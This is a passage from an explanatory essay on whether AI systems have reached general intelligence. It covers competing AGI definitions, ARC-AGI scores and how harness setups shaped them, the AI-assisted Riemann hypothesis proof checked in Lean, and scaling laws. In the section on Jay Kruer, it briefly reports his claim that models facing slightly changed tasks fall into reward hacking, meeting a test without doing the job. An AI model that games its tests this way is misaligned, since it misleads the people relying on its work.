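Other definitions compare a system's range of abilities with a person's. *A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), defines AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They took ten broad abilities from a leading psychological theory of human intelligence and gave each a maximum of ten points.

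| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Psychologists drew up the list for people, so nobody can drop the abilities a model lacks without others noticing. But *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that it measures coverage of different areas, not whether a system can transfer its abilities to new conditions. The total can also mislead. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system that scored 90% overall but zero for storing memories would still have a kind of amnesia. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects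 to a simple average of the scores because it lets strengths in some abilities make up for failures in others. Multiplying the ten scores instead of adding them would give GPT-5 a total of zero.

In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in Nature that language models already have general intelligence. They use a common definition, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. According to Erika Johnson of the University of California San Diego, they look for breadth across areas such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and for depth within each. They sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest is adequate conversation, the next includes olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem solving, and the highest is revolutionary scientific discovery. They conclude that models have reached the first two tiers and that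 few people reach the highest.

Much of their case appeals to fairness. No individual knows everything, and people credit one another with general intelligence on weaker evidence than the models have already provided. They also deny that general intelligence requires a body, independent goals or fast learning. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a discussion among philosophers, includes their example of two equally good chess masters, one of whom took ten years to reach that level and the other one year. But Chollet would expect the faster learner to do better if both took up an unfamiliar game, and by intelligence he means this ability to learn new things.

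### Replies to the Nature comment

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their reply in Nature, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus accuse Chen and his colleagues of weakening the original meaning of AGI. (Marcus also co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*.) They argue that developers can train models for benchmarks, and that good answers don't reveal the process behind them. Psychologists trained pigeons to pick out photographs with people in them, and the pigeons could do this with new photographs, but that didn't show they could reason flexibly. In a study of news sources, models often gave the same ratings as people but stayed confident when the evidence was thin, while people were more cautious.

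Quattrociocchi and colleagues undermine part of their own reply by citing Legg and Hutter's definition as part of the original standard. That definition is entirely about behaviour, so a system that achieved goals in enough environments would meet it whatever process it used. Their stronger point is that the models were brittle in unfamiliar conditions and depended on people to set and correct their work. This is an empirical claim about the models of early 2026, so it may not hold for later ones.

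On Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin repeats Block's objection that a large enough lookup table could produce the right behaviour. He adds that a shopper can normally recognise fruit at a glance, but should look harder after learning that people have spent years making convincing imitations. For the same reason, he thinks, a good answer is better evidence of intelligence when it comes from a person than when it comes from a machine built to produce such answers. This is a reason to demand more evidence of intelligence from models, but it doesn't show that they would fail to provide it.

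Daniel Story finds the Nature comment inconsistent because it defines AGI by the tasks humans can do, but dismisses the demand for bodily skills as a bias towards humans. *Turing cycles* (2026) objects mainly to the question of whether a model has human-level intelligence. It argues that human-level intelligence is a mixture of abilities, so the question may be about several things that don't occur together in a machine.

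### A puzzle in the style of ARC-AGI

Chollet created the first ARC-AGI test in 2019 to measure how well systems cope with new problems. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids that follow the same hidden rule. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to another grid. Real grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, but a made-up puzzle with a single row shows the idea:

| | Before | After |
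|---|---|---|
| First example | red, empty, empty, empty, empty | red, red, red, red, red |
| Second example | empty, blue, empty, grey, empty | empty, blue, blue, grey, empty |
| Test | green, empty, empty, grey, empty | ? |

The first example fits the rule that the colour fills the whole row, but the second doesn't, since two of its cells stay empty. Both examples fit the rule that the colour spreads to the right until it reaches a grey cell or the edge, which gives the answer green, green, green, grey, empty. They also fit the rule that red spreads by four cells and blue by one, but that rule gives no answer for green. The solver has to prefer simple rules, as in Legg and Hutter's number series.

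Each ARC-AGI puzzle has its own rule, so remembering the answers to other puzzles shouldn't help. The puzzles require only basic ideas about objects, shapes and so on. In the first competition, in 2020, the winning program solved about 20% of them by searching through combinations of hand-written operations.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has puzzles with several interacting rules. They take people about five minutes on average, compared with 30 seconds for puzzles in the original ARC-AGI. Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 scored 3% in May 2025. By that December, the best commercial model ARC Prize had verified was Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 37.6%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026, according to ARC Prize's results table.

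### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. There are no instructions, so the player has to find out what the keys do and what counts as winning. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered only games that at least two of them completed. Its statement that humans can solve all of the games therefore doesn't mean that a typical person can. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

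The score depends on how many actions a player needs. If a typical successful tester finishes a level in *h* actions and the model takes *a*, the model's score for that level is

*S* = min(1.15, *h*/*a*)²

A model that takes 100 actions on a level where a person took 10 scores (10/100)², or 1%. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels the weights are 1/15, 2/15 and so on up to 5/15. A cap stops a model from making up for unfinished levels by being very efficient on others.

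At release, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of the leading models, at 0.5%. A model would get that score by finishing only the first level, as efficiently as a person, in about one game in 13. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard setup it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). A model could score 70.3% by finishing every level with about 19% more actions than the human baseline, or by matching the baseline in seven games out of ten and finishing no levels in the rest.

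### Why the scores rose so quickly

The setup, which ARC Prize calls a harness, determines what a model can remember from one move to the next. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's researchers found that the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted older moves as the record grew. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning, and summarising old material instead of deleting it, raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that one standard setup keeps comparisons between companies fair.

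It is easy to misread the size of the improvement, because the figures most people quoted came from different setups. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that its own coverage had compared Sol's 7.8% on the standard setup with 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra on the adapted one. The fairer comparison is along a row or down a column:

| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup |
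|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | 92.5% | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

The adapted setup added 37 points to GPT-6 Astra's score, but changing the model added 55 points on the standard setup, so the adapted setup can't account for the whole rise. The adapted setup also keeps a model's own notes and reasoning, which is useful in any long task, whereas some researchers had built harnesses with particular public games in mind. One of these harnesses raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another.

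The improvement between models could still come from training aimed at the format. The ARC Prize Foundation believes this happened with the earlier tests, whether or not developers intended it. A developer can ask a model to invent similar puzzles, check its solutions automatically and train it on the correct ones, millions of times. When the foundation tested Gemini 3, the model's reasoning correctly matched the numbers in the grids to ARC's colours, such as 3 for green, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. GPT-5.6 Sol's results also fit this explanation, since it had almost solved ARC-AGI-2 but did badly at the new games. Even with its memory restored, it scored only 38.3% on the easier public set.

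There is also good evidence that models have become better at handling novelty. Developers can't see the private games, and the foundation deliberately made them unlike the public ones. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, on the adapted setup, the model needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The model's notes listed the objects in each game, the rules it had inferred and the moves it planned. A model that only recognised familiar games would have had little use for such notes, although practice on many similar games might have taught it to write them.

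Practice doesn't necessarily make the result unfair, as people who have played many video games also learn new ones faster. The question is how far the benefit extends. The next unfamiliar test should help to answer this, because the explanations lead to different predictions:

| If the rise came mostly from | Scores on the next unfamiliar test should be |
|---|---|
| Better handling of novelty | High from the first day, on an ordinary general-purpose setup |
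| Training aimed at the format | Low at first even on a good setup, then higher in models trained after the release |
| Help from the setup | Low on a setup with poor memory, then higher for the same model once it can keep its notes |

The release of ARC-AGI-3 was one such test, and the models of March 2026 failed it. Nobody has yet run an equivalent test on the models of late 2026. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reported in July that ARC Prize was already working on ARC-AGI-4. The first scores on that benchmark will be more informative than any further gains on ARC-AGI-3.

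Even a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 wouldn't show that a model fully meets Chollet's definition, because the test counts actions in the game and ignores how much the model computes between them. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% at a cost of $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while the human testers received roughly $13 per game they tried, plus bonuses. ARC Prize doesn't call the model an AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the real world often has neither.

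### One model under each definition

GPT-6.2 Astra gets a different verdict depending on the definition.

| Definition of general intelligence | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|
| High expected reward over all computable environments | Nobody can calculate its score |
| Learning any new skill as efficiently as people do | 100% or 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests only a small part of this |
| An educated adult's level in ten abilities | No published score, but GPT-5 had 57% |
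| Breadth and depth comparable to an individual person's | Passes, if the models of early 2026 did |

The model is the same in every row, so people who agree about everything it can do may still disagree about whether it is an AGI. More test results won't settle that disagreement.

### Breadth in late 2026

Some of the newest evidence comes from tasks very different from the text prediction that language models were trained on. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, Artificial Analysis (2026) had general-purpose models control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 attempts. Hendrycks and colleagues leave movement out of their ten abilities, so this result wouldn't add to a model's score on their scale. It still weakens the idea that language models can only talk about physical actions, though a simulation is more forgiving than the real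 world.

Forecasting is a useful test because nobody knows the answers when the questions are set, so a model can't have memorised them. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) reports that AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026. The contest is open to people and machines, and no AI had won it before. In a separate comparison, Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) found a statistical tie between ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, down from 20 points in spring 2025. These bots may combine a model with searches and other software, so the results show what a whole system can do.

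Models can also play some commercial games. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol finished Pokémon FireRed and beat a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, which came out after the model's training data ended, though the model had presumably read a lot about the first Slay the Spire. Together with the results in mathematics and programming, this makes it hard to describe the models as narrow in the way Deep Blue was, although a system with a wide range of abilities can still lack an important one.

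### Learning that lasts

A new employee who makes a mistake on Monday can usually avoid it on Friday without a reminder. But a language model's weights normally stay the same while people use it. What it learns in a conversation exists only in the text of that conversation, and is lost afterward unless software saves it and supplies it later.

Hendrycks and colleagues gave both GPT-4 and GPT-5 zero for storing long-term memories. Their sample tasks include recalling the name of someone the user introduced the day before, or formatting a balance sheet to a standard discussed earlier in the week. They describe long prompts and search tools as workarounds that can hide this gap. A long prompt can hold a whole software project, but it takes a lot of computation to process and doesn't scale well to weeks of experience. They suggest adding a module that keeps adjusting some of the model's weights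 while the model is in use.

Their scores are more than a year old, and newer agents have better workarounds. GPT-6 Astra kept useful notes throughout a game, and agents can also pass notes to other agents. In *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set*, Bedi (2026) had an agent running GPT-5.6 write manuals for the public games. An agent running the weaker Gemini 3.7 Flash then scored 96% using those manuals.

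Whether such notes count as learning depends partly on what they have to preserve. A manual works well for remembering which key opens a door, but poorly for storing the judgement a doctor acquires over years of seeing patients, much of which the doctor couldn't write down. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, a September 2026 opinion piece from the consultancy Forrester, makes a similar complaint about everyday work. It accepts that GPT-6 Astra is an AGI by the firm's own definition, but says that today's models don't adapt to a person's preferences over months or build up shared context as a colleague does.

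This gap matters most under Chollet's definition. A system that learns a game quickly but has to relearn it the next day hasn't acquired the skill the way a person would. The gap matters less under the definition in the Nature comment, since people with severe amnesia can still reason and converse well, and few would deny that they are intelligent.

### Libraries, markets and agents

Some researchers think all these tests start from the wrong question. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans, 2025) compares the models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use information that others have gathered. A market price, for example, sums up what thousands of buyers and sellers know. A library makes its readers better informed, but it would be odd to ask whether it is more intelligent than a librarian.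 On this view, it is more useful to ask how a model changes what people can find out, what it leaves out and who benefits.

Language models learned from text that millions of people wrote, and they do best where people have written a great deal. But people depend on shared knowledge too. In *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, Pothos and Widdows (2026) tie human achievement in science and technology to the huge communities of knowledge that language makes possible. A mathematician who has read many other people's proofs can still be intelligent, so learning from a culture doesn't rule out intelligence in a model either.

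The comparison with a library fits agents less well, because a library doesn't look things up for itself. One ARC-AGI-3 game is a maze with guards, and no book describes it. GPT-6 Astra, which had a tool for running code, wrote a program to find routes, added rules for combat, modelled the moving patrols and compared its predictions with what happened on the screen. A defender of the cultural view could reply that programmers had already written thousands of maze solvers for the model to learn from, and that it played only because someone told it to.

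Chen and his colleagues accept that agents usually act only when a user gives them a task, but don't think this matters for general intelligence. They compare a language model to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked. On Daily Nous, Will Conner objects that general intelligence plausibly includes forming new goals in new situations. ARC-AGI-3 tests a limited version of this ability, since the prompt tells the model to win but the model has to work out what counts as winning.

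Acting without being asked isn't enough to make a system intelligent, since a thermostat does that too. A better reason to keep asking how intelligent an agent is comes from situations that stored knowledge doesn't cover. Bedi's manuals were fully a cultural technology, because they let one agent use what another had learned. But before the manuals existed, an agent had to work out the rules by playing the games.

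## What AI's mathematical proofs of 2026 show

GPT-6 Astra could have solved its maze by imitating existing programs, but a model could not have read the solution to a famous open problem in mathematics, because none existed. AI's 2026 proofs are therefore the hardest results to explain for anyone who thinks that language models only repeat what they have seen.

### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann put forward a hypothesis about the zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. The zeros are the inputs for which the function's value is 0. Apart from some that are easy to describe, they all lie in a vertical strip of the complex plane, where the real part of the input is between 0 and 1. His hypothesis is that all the zeros in this strip are on its center line, where the real part is 1/2.

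The zeros determine how regularly the primes are spaced. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) explains the hypothesis using a model in which each whole number *x* above 1 has a 1/ln *x* chance of being prime, independently of the others. If the hypothesis is true, the actual number of primes up to *n* differs from the model's prediction by no more than about √*n*. There are about 1.8 × 10²² primes below 10²⁴, so an error of around 10¹² would leave roughly the first ten digits correct.

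AI first made partial progress on the Riemann hypothesis. In August, Claude failed to prove it but raised the share of zeros known to be on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%. According to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*, Anthropic didn't expect the same techniques to lead to a full proof. On 6 October, OpenAI released a proof, by an unreleased model, that no zero has a real part above 7/8. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) explain in *On mass-produced math* that mathematicians had previously ruled out zeros only in a narrowing sliver at the edge of the critical strip. The new theorem limits the error in estimating the number of primes up to *n* to roughly *n*^(7/8). For *n* = 10²⁴, that is 10²¹, or about 5% of the primes up to *n*.

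### What Alpöge and Claude each did

Levent Alpöge had been working with Claude for months by then. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that his timeline of the proof starts on 6 October, with an idea from OpenAI's announcement, and ends on 16 November. On 20 November he posted a four-page note and 17.4 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. He and Claude had also drafted a prose version of more than 250,000 pages, which he chose not to publish.

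*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) describes how the argument derives from a method that Stepanov used to prove a version of the hypothesis for curves over finite fields, which are number systems with finitely many elements. Stepanov put an upper limit on the number of solutions to an equation by constructing a polynomial that is zero at every solution. If the polynomial has degree 1,000, it has at most 1,000 zeros, so the equation has at most 1,000 solutions. But a zero can count more than once, as 3 does in (*x* − 3)². If every solution is a zero that counts ten times, there are at most 100 solutions.

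Ordinary whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a tenfold zero. Alpöge writes, in the passage of the note that Mowshowitz quotes, that he wanted to combine two ideas from a simpler setting and guided the work towards a similar situation in the real problem. Claude then suggested imitating the repeated zeros with a long chain of theta lifts, each of which turns one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over the primes up to *X*, the chain's length grows like √*X*, so a sum up to a million would need a chain of about a thousand lifts. Alpöge gives this as one of tens of examples and says that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

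A person chose the problem and the strategy, and the model came up with at least one central idea. Alpöge admits that he hasn't yet mastered large parts of the argument, which suggests that those parts did not come from him. Still, he works for Anthropic and announced the proof a day after the company's stock-market debut, though he rejects the cynical reading of the timing. Anyone can check the code to see whether the proof is correct, but judging who deserves credit for what depends much more on his word.

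### How Lean checks a proof

To prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers *a* = 2*m* and *b* = 2*n* is even, a proof has to provide a number that gives *a* + *b* when doubled. Lean accepts *m* + *n* if the proof also justifies the step from 2*m* + 2*n* to 2(*m* + *n*), but returns an error for *m* × *n*. Lean's kernel, the small program that makes the final decision, applies the same logical rules whether the proposal came from an expert or a lucky guess.

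Alpöge's code contains about 819,000 theorems and lemmas (smaller results that help prove larger ones). Within a day, dozens of people had compiled it. The code could still have proved something subtly different from the Riemann hypothesis, so the Lean and Mathlib communities put the standard statement in a separate file and used two tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem matched it. Lean could also have had a bug, and Aaronson notes that past bugs have allowed proofs of 0 = 1. Volunteers therefore ran the proof through several independently written checkers, two of which come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof.

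The Riemann hypothesis is now a theorem. Five days after the announcement, and again working with Claude, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version of the proof about 76,000 lines long. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports that all six proof-checking kernels in his test accepted it.

### Why blind search would fail

An agent can use the proof checker Lean in a loop, in which the model proposes a step, Lean accepts it or returns an error, and the model proposes another. Lean checks only whether each step is valid, so the model has to find steps that lead to the theorem. Lean would accept 1 + 1 = 2, then 2 + 1 = 3, and so on forever, without the proof getting any closer to the theorem.

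Suppose that Lean has thrown out every invalid option in the 76,000-line proof, that just two valid ones remain at each line, and that only one of the two leads to the theorem. Real proofs offer far more choices than this. The number of attempts then depends on what else guides the search:

| What guides the search | Attempts needed, at most |
|---|---|
| Nothing until the last line | 2⁷⁶⁰⁰⁰, or about 10²²⁸⁷⁸ |
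| 7,600 well-chosen intermediate goals, ten lines apart | 7,600 × 2¹⁰, or about 7.8 million |
| A signal at every line that shows whether it helps | 76,000 × 2, or 152,000 |

A machine that had tried a billion billion proofs every second since the Big Bang would have tried fewer than 10³⁶. Even if 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ different proofs would work, only about one random attempt in 10¹²⁸⁷⁸ would succeed.

The same search becomes easy with the right intermediate goals. Lean can check whether a proof reaches a goal, but someone or something else has to choose the goals, and that choice carries most of the information. Alpöge supplied some of that information, but he can't have supplied most of it in detail, because 819,000 theorems and lemmas in six weeks is about 20,000 a day. Claude must have chosen nearly all of them, though many are presumably routine.

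Good choices alone aren't enough either. A model that picked the useful line 99% of the time, but could never go back, would finish the 76,000 lines about once in 10³³² attempts. A model also has to notice when a valid argument is leading nowhere, which Lean doesn't detect. Luck therefore can't explain the proof. How the model recognises a promising step is still an open question, and it could well do so by the step's likeness to steps in earlier proofs.

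### Hundreds of other results

In mid-2025, the biggest news about AI and mathematics was that AI systems had won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. By December 2026, as djbinder notes in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, had solved dozens of open problems in a few months. The Riemann hypothesis is the most famous of these, but Alpöge steered the work, so the proof shows little about what a model can do alone. In September, an OpenAI model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down by giving a fluid infinite speed at some point. Lean certified that proof too. Scientific American reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had taken up the problem after learning that he and Alpöge were using a particular method on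 a related one. OpenAI denied the allegation.

OpenAI's October release, which covers 372 open problems, is better evidence on this point. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports the company's statement that almost all the results came from a single agent with a single prompt. The theorem about zeros above 7/8 was an exception. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the results, so outsiders can't rule out that the other prompts contained useful hints.

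The model had attempted about 4,000 problems. It fully solved 63% of the 372, or about 234, which is 6% of everything it tried. Leech and colleagues counted complete Lean certificates for 42% of the results. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. By late November, according to Aaronson, nobody had needed to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, though several without one had failed. A 6% success rate would be astonishing for a mathematician, since most never solve a well-known open problem, but the model will still probably fail on a particular problem that someone needs solved.

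The models might have solved only problems of one easy kind. Problems that a counterexample can settle are the obvious candidate, because a search can sometimes find one without insight. For example, the formula *n*² + *n* + 41 gives a prime number for every *n* from 0 to 39, but for 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. A program that tried each number in turn, starting from 0, would need only 41 attempts to refute the claim that the formula always gives primes. But checking individual cases, however many, cannot prove a claim about all numbers.

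Leech and colleagues counted 78 counterexamples among OpenAI's 372 results, or 21%. Most of the results were general proofs, so skill at finding counterexamples can't explain the release as a whole.

In August, after OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) pointed out in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* that the models were good at more than counterexamples. He doubted that they were better than people at every part of mathematics, because models that fast would then have produced far more results. Two months later, a model did produce far more, but it had no results for over 90% of the problems it attempted, so his doubt is still partly justified.

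Public models working on their own did much worse in a controlled test. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, gave five AI systems 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a budget of $300 per problem and no human help. Each solution had to pass Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the others solved none. Bloom had picked the problems for their interest and difficulty, so the score isn't comparable with OpenAI's 6%. The test avoids several weaknesses that the mathematician Terence Tao had pointed out in AI companies' announcements, such as undisclosed failures, costs and human guidance. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, reports that the best model got six or seven out of ten right in First Proof, a June test with an easier kind of research question.

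### Gary Marcus and the comparison with Deep Blue

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, calls the result "genuinely amazing" but doesn't think it is a sign of general intelligence. He argues that current AI could not have found the proof without Alpöge. The AI also needed Lean and Mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that people had built over many years. Mathlib is presumably of little use in biology or business. The proof reminds him of Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov, an amazing use of brute force that didn't generalise to much else.

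He is right that the proof came from a team and its tools. The October results weaken the general point about human guidance, though they don't show that a model could have proved the Riemann hypothesis alone. Lean and Mathlib were also available to everyone before Claude was, and nobody had used them to prove the hypothesis. The checker became useful for this because Claude could write proposals worth checking.

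"Brute force" is a misleading description of that contribution, because an exhaustive search would not yet have got past the first few hundred lines. Deep Blue didn't search blindly either. It scored positions using rules its programmers had refined with help from chess experts. The comparison with Deep Blue is fairer as a warning about generality. In *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* (2026), written the day after OpenAI's release, Marcus said that the system could be a real step towards AGI or just a clever use of Lean and artificial training data, and that OpenAI had disclosed too little for anyone to tell. Proving more theorems won't settle the question, because we would expect more theorems in either case.

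### Jay Kruer on exact specifications

Kruer gives a more detailed version of this doubt in *why i'm still bearish on LLMs after navier-stokes*, an essay that predates the Riemann proof. Kruer argues that models generalise well only to tasks very close to the ones developers have trained them on. Small changes to those tasks lead to failure or to reward hacking, which means satisfying the test without doing the job. Kruer's remedy is to specify exactly what counts as success, and pure mathematics is the best possible case for this because the theorem states exactly what must be proved, mathematicians have examined that statement for decades, and the developers of Lean designed the proof checker to be hard to cheat.

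Most work is specified much less precisely than a mathematical problem. Chip design comes closer than most, and Kruer says a typical processor project has about three engineers writing specifications and testing for every one who designs. If a firm has to describe a task that precisely before it can trust a model with it, writing the description may cost more than doing the work.

The claim about specification is convincing, and the Riemann proof fits it. The claim about closeness is harder to assess because it depends on how one measures the distance between tasks. If proving any theorem in Lean counts as the same kind of task, the Riemann hypothesis is close to what the models practised. But such tasks range from theorems about the sum of two even numbers to the most famous open problem in mathematics, and a system that generalises that far is quite general. If closeness instead means similarity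 in content to solved problems, the Riemann hypothesis seems far from them, since mathematicians had failed to prove it for 167 years.

Mowshowitz quotes the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI. Yudkowsky and Kruer agree that testing is what matters, but they reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about how much of the world's important work can be tested.

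### Proofs that nobody understands

The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede raise a different objection in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They argue that a proof should be something mathematicians can understand and share. For most of history, a person who proved a theorem had to grasp the ideas that made it true, and other people could then learn those ideas, build on them, and check the proof for themselves. A formal proof can be correct in every line without giving anyone that understanding.

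People can't learn much from the Riemann proof yet. Maier wrote on 23 November that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain it from beginning to end. Rubinstein has started a guide in ordinary mathematical language, with help from three AI systems. Its second version has 265 pages and derives the hypothesis from 13 simpler statements, but doesn't fully prove any of them. Aaronson thinks mathematicians will probably need years to reconstruct the ideas. In an earlier post, *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) argued that if people understood the ideas in OpenAI's 372 solutions, they could use them to do all sorts of new things, unless they were happy to leave that to AI as well.

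This complaint is reasonable, but it doesn't cast doubt on the models' ability, since it would also apply to 17 million lines of uncommented code left behind by a human genius. The lack of a readable explanation is also weak evidence that Claude doesn't understand the proof, because finding an argument and explaining it are different skills, in people too.

### Which kinds of pattern matching the proofs rule out

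Aaronson used the old label "stochastic parrots" in his headline as a joke, then had to add a note because many readers thought he was belittling the models. The joke depends on the proofs being new, since a parrot can only repeat what it has heard.

Verbatim recall can't explain the Riemann proof as a whole, because there was no finished proof to recall. The mathematician Alessandro Masullo has a 940-page manuscript that takes a different approach, but Mowshowitz reports that Masullo himself says it is far from ready. Claude may have recalled many of the published theorems that the proof uses, as any number theorist would. Fitting the problem to a remembered template would not have been enough either, because Stepanov's method, a well-known template, lacked exactly the part that Claude's chain of theta lifts supplied. Interpolation might suggest some routine steps, but an argument halfway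 between two valid proofs is usually not valid, and Lean accepts a proof only if every step is valid.

Carrying an idea from curves over finite fields to the whole numbers applies an abstract pattern by analogy, and much of the other work looks similar. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick of his, which replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a different field. He found the trick, and two papers based on it, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart", and he called the solutions deeply creative. The model had learned the trick from people, but it had also worked out where else the trick would help, which is a large part of what mathematicians do.

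A sceptic can therefore still say that the models match patterns, as long as "patterns" includes analogies of this kind and learned methods of proof. This broader claim no longer implies that the models can't reason. The proofs also give little evidence of how the same models handle other questions. A model that transfers a method between two branches of geometry may still answer a riddle from memory, and only tests with riddles can show whether it does.

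### What success without a checker would add

Even in mathematics, the models must make some judgements that no program can check at the time. When Claude chose a lemma, Lean could confirm that it was true, but not that it would be useful 50,000 lines later. People need the same kind of judgement in medicine, law and business. Reinforcement learning can teach it in mathematics because Lean shows which attempts succeeded. This is harder in business, where the result of a company's strategy may take years to appear and has many causes.

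Good results on work like that would show that the models' sense of what is promising carries over from fields with a checker to fields without one. Marcus and Kruer both expect it to carry over badly, so these results would be evidence against their view, which another theorem would not be. The results would have to come from new cases, judged by experts who don't know who or what produced the work, because plausible wrong answers are hard to spot.

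Choosing which questions to ask is one such task. Häggström (2026), in *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, describes a colleague who argued that AI is not creative because no AI has posed a question as great as the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström calls this moving the goalposts, since a question takes years to become that famous and the best models have done independent research-level mathematics for less than one year. He is right to reject this standard, but it would be fair to require that experts find a model's questions worth working on. When models designed tests of AI for METR, the tests did not meet even this lower standard.

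## Whether further progress will produce general intelligence

A model that can't design a useful test of AI this year may be able to next year, so a list of present failures doesn't much trouble people who expect language models to become generally intelligent. Their argument has three premises:

1. A model's prediction error falls as its training grows.
2. Lower prediction error brings wider ability.
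3. More training or modest changes can close the gaps that remain.

If all three premises are true and developers keep improving the models, the models should become generally intelligent. But a trend that supports the first premise may not be evidence for the third.

### Prediction error and computing power

In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They found that a model's loss on new text falls along a smooth curve as its computing power, training data and number of weights grow, a result that the podcast CoRecursive uses to explain why buying more chips worked so well. A common formula for such a curve is

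*L* = *L*₀ + *a* · *C*^(−*b*)

Here *L* is the average loss and *C* is the computing power used in training. *L*₀ is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because nobody's next word is completely predictable. Researchers find *a* and *b* by fitting the curve to their results.

If *b* is 0.05, close to the value Kaplan and colleagues found for computing power, then ten times the computing power cuts the reducible part of the error by about 11%, since 10^(−0.05) is about 0.89.

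| Computing power | Reducible error that remains |
|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 89% |
| 100 times as much | 79% |
| 1,000 times as much | 71% |
| About a million times as much | 50% |

Optimists point to the smoothness of the curve, and sceptics to the expense of moving along it. The curve also implies a gradual slowdown. If computing power grows by the same factor every year, the reducible error shrinks by the same percentage, so the absolute reduction gets smaller each year.

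OpenAI's models haven't followed that pattern. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the loss of the company's base models on a sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce OpenAI's major results in mathematics.

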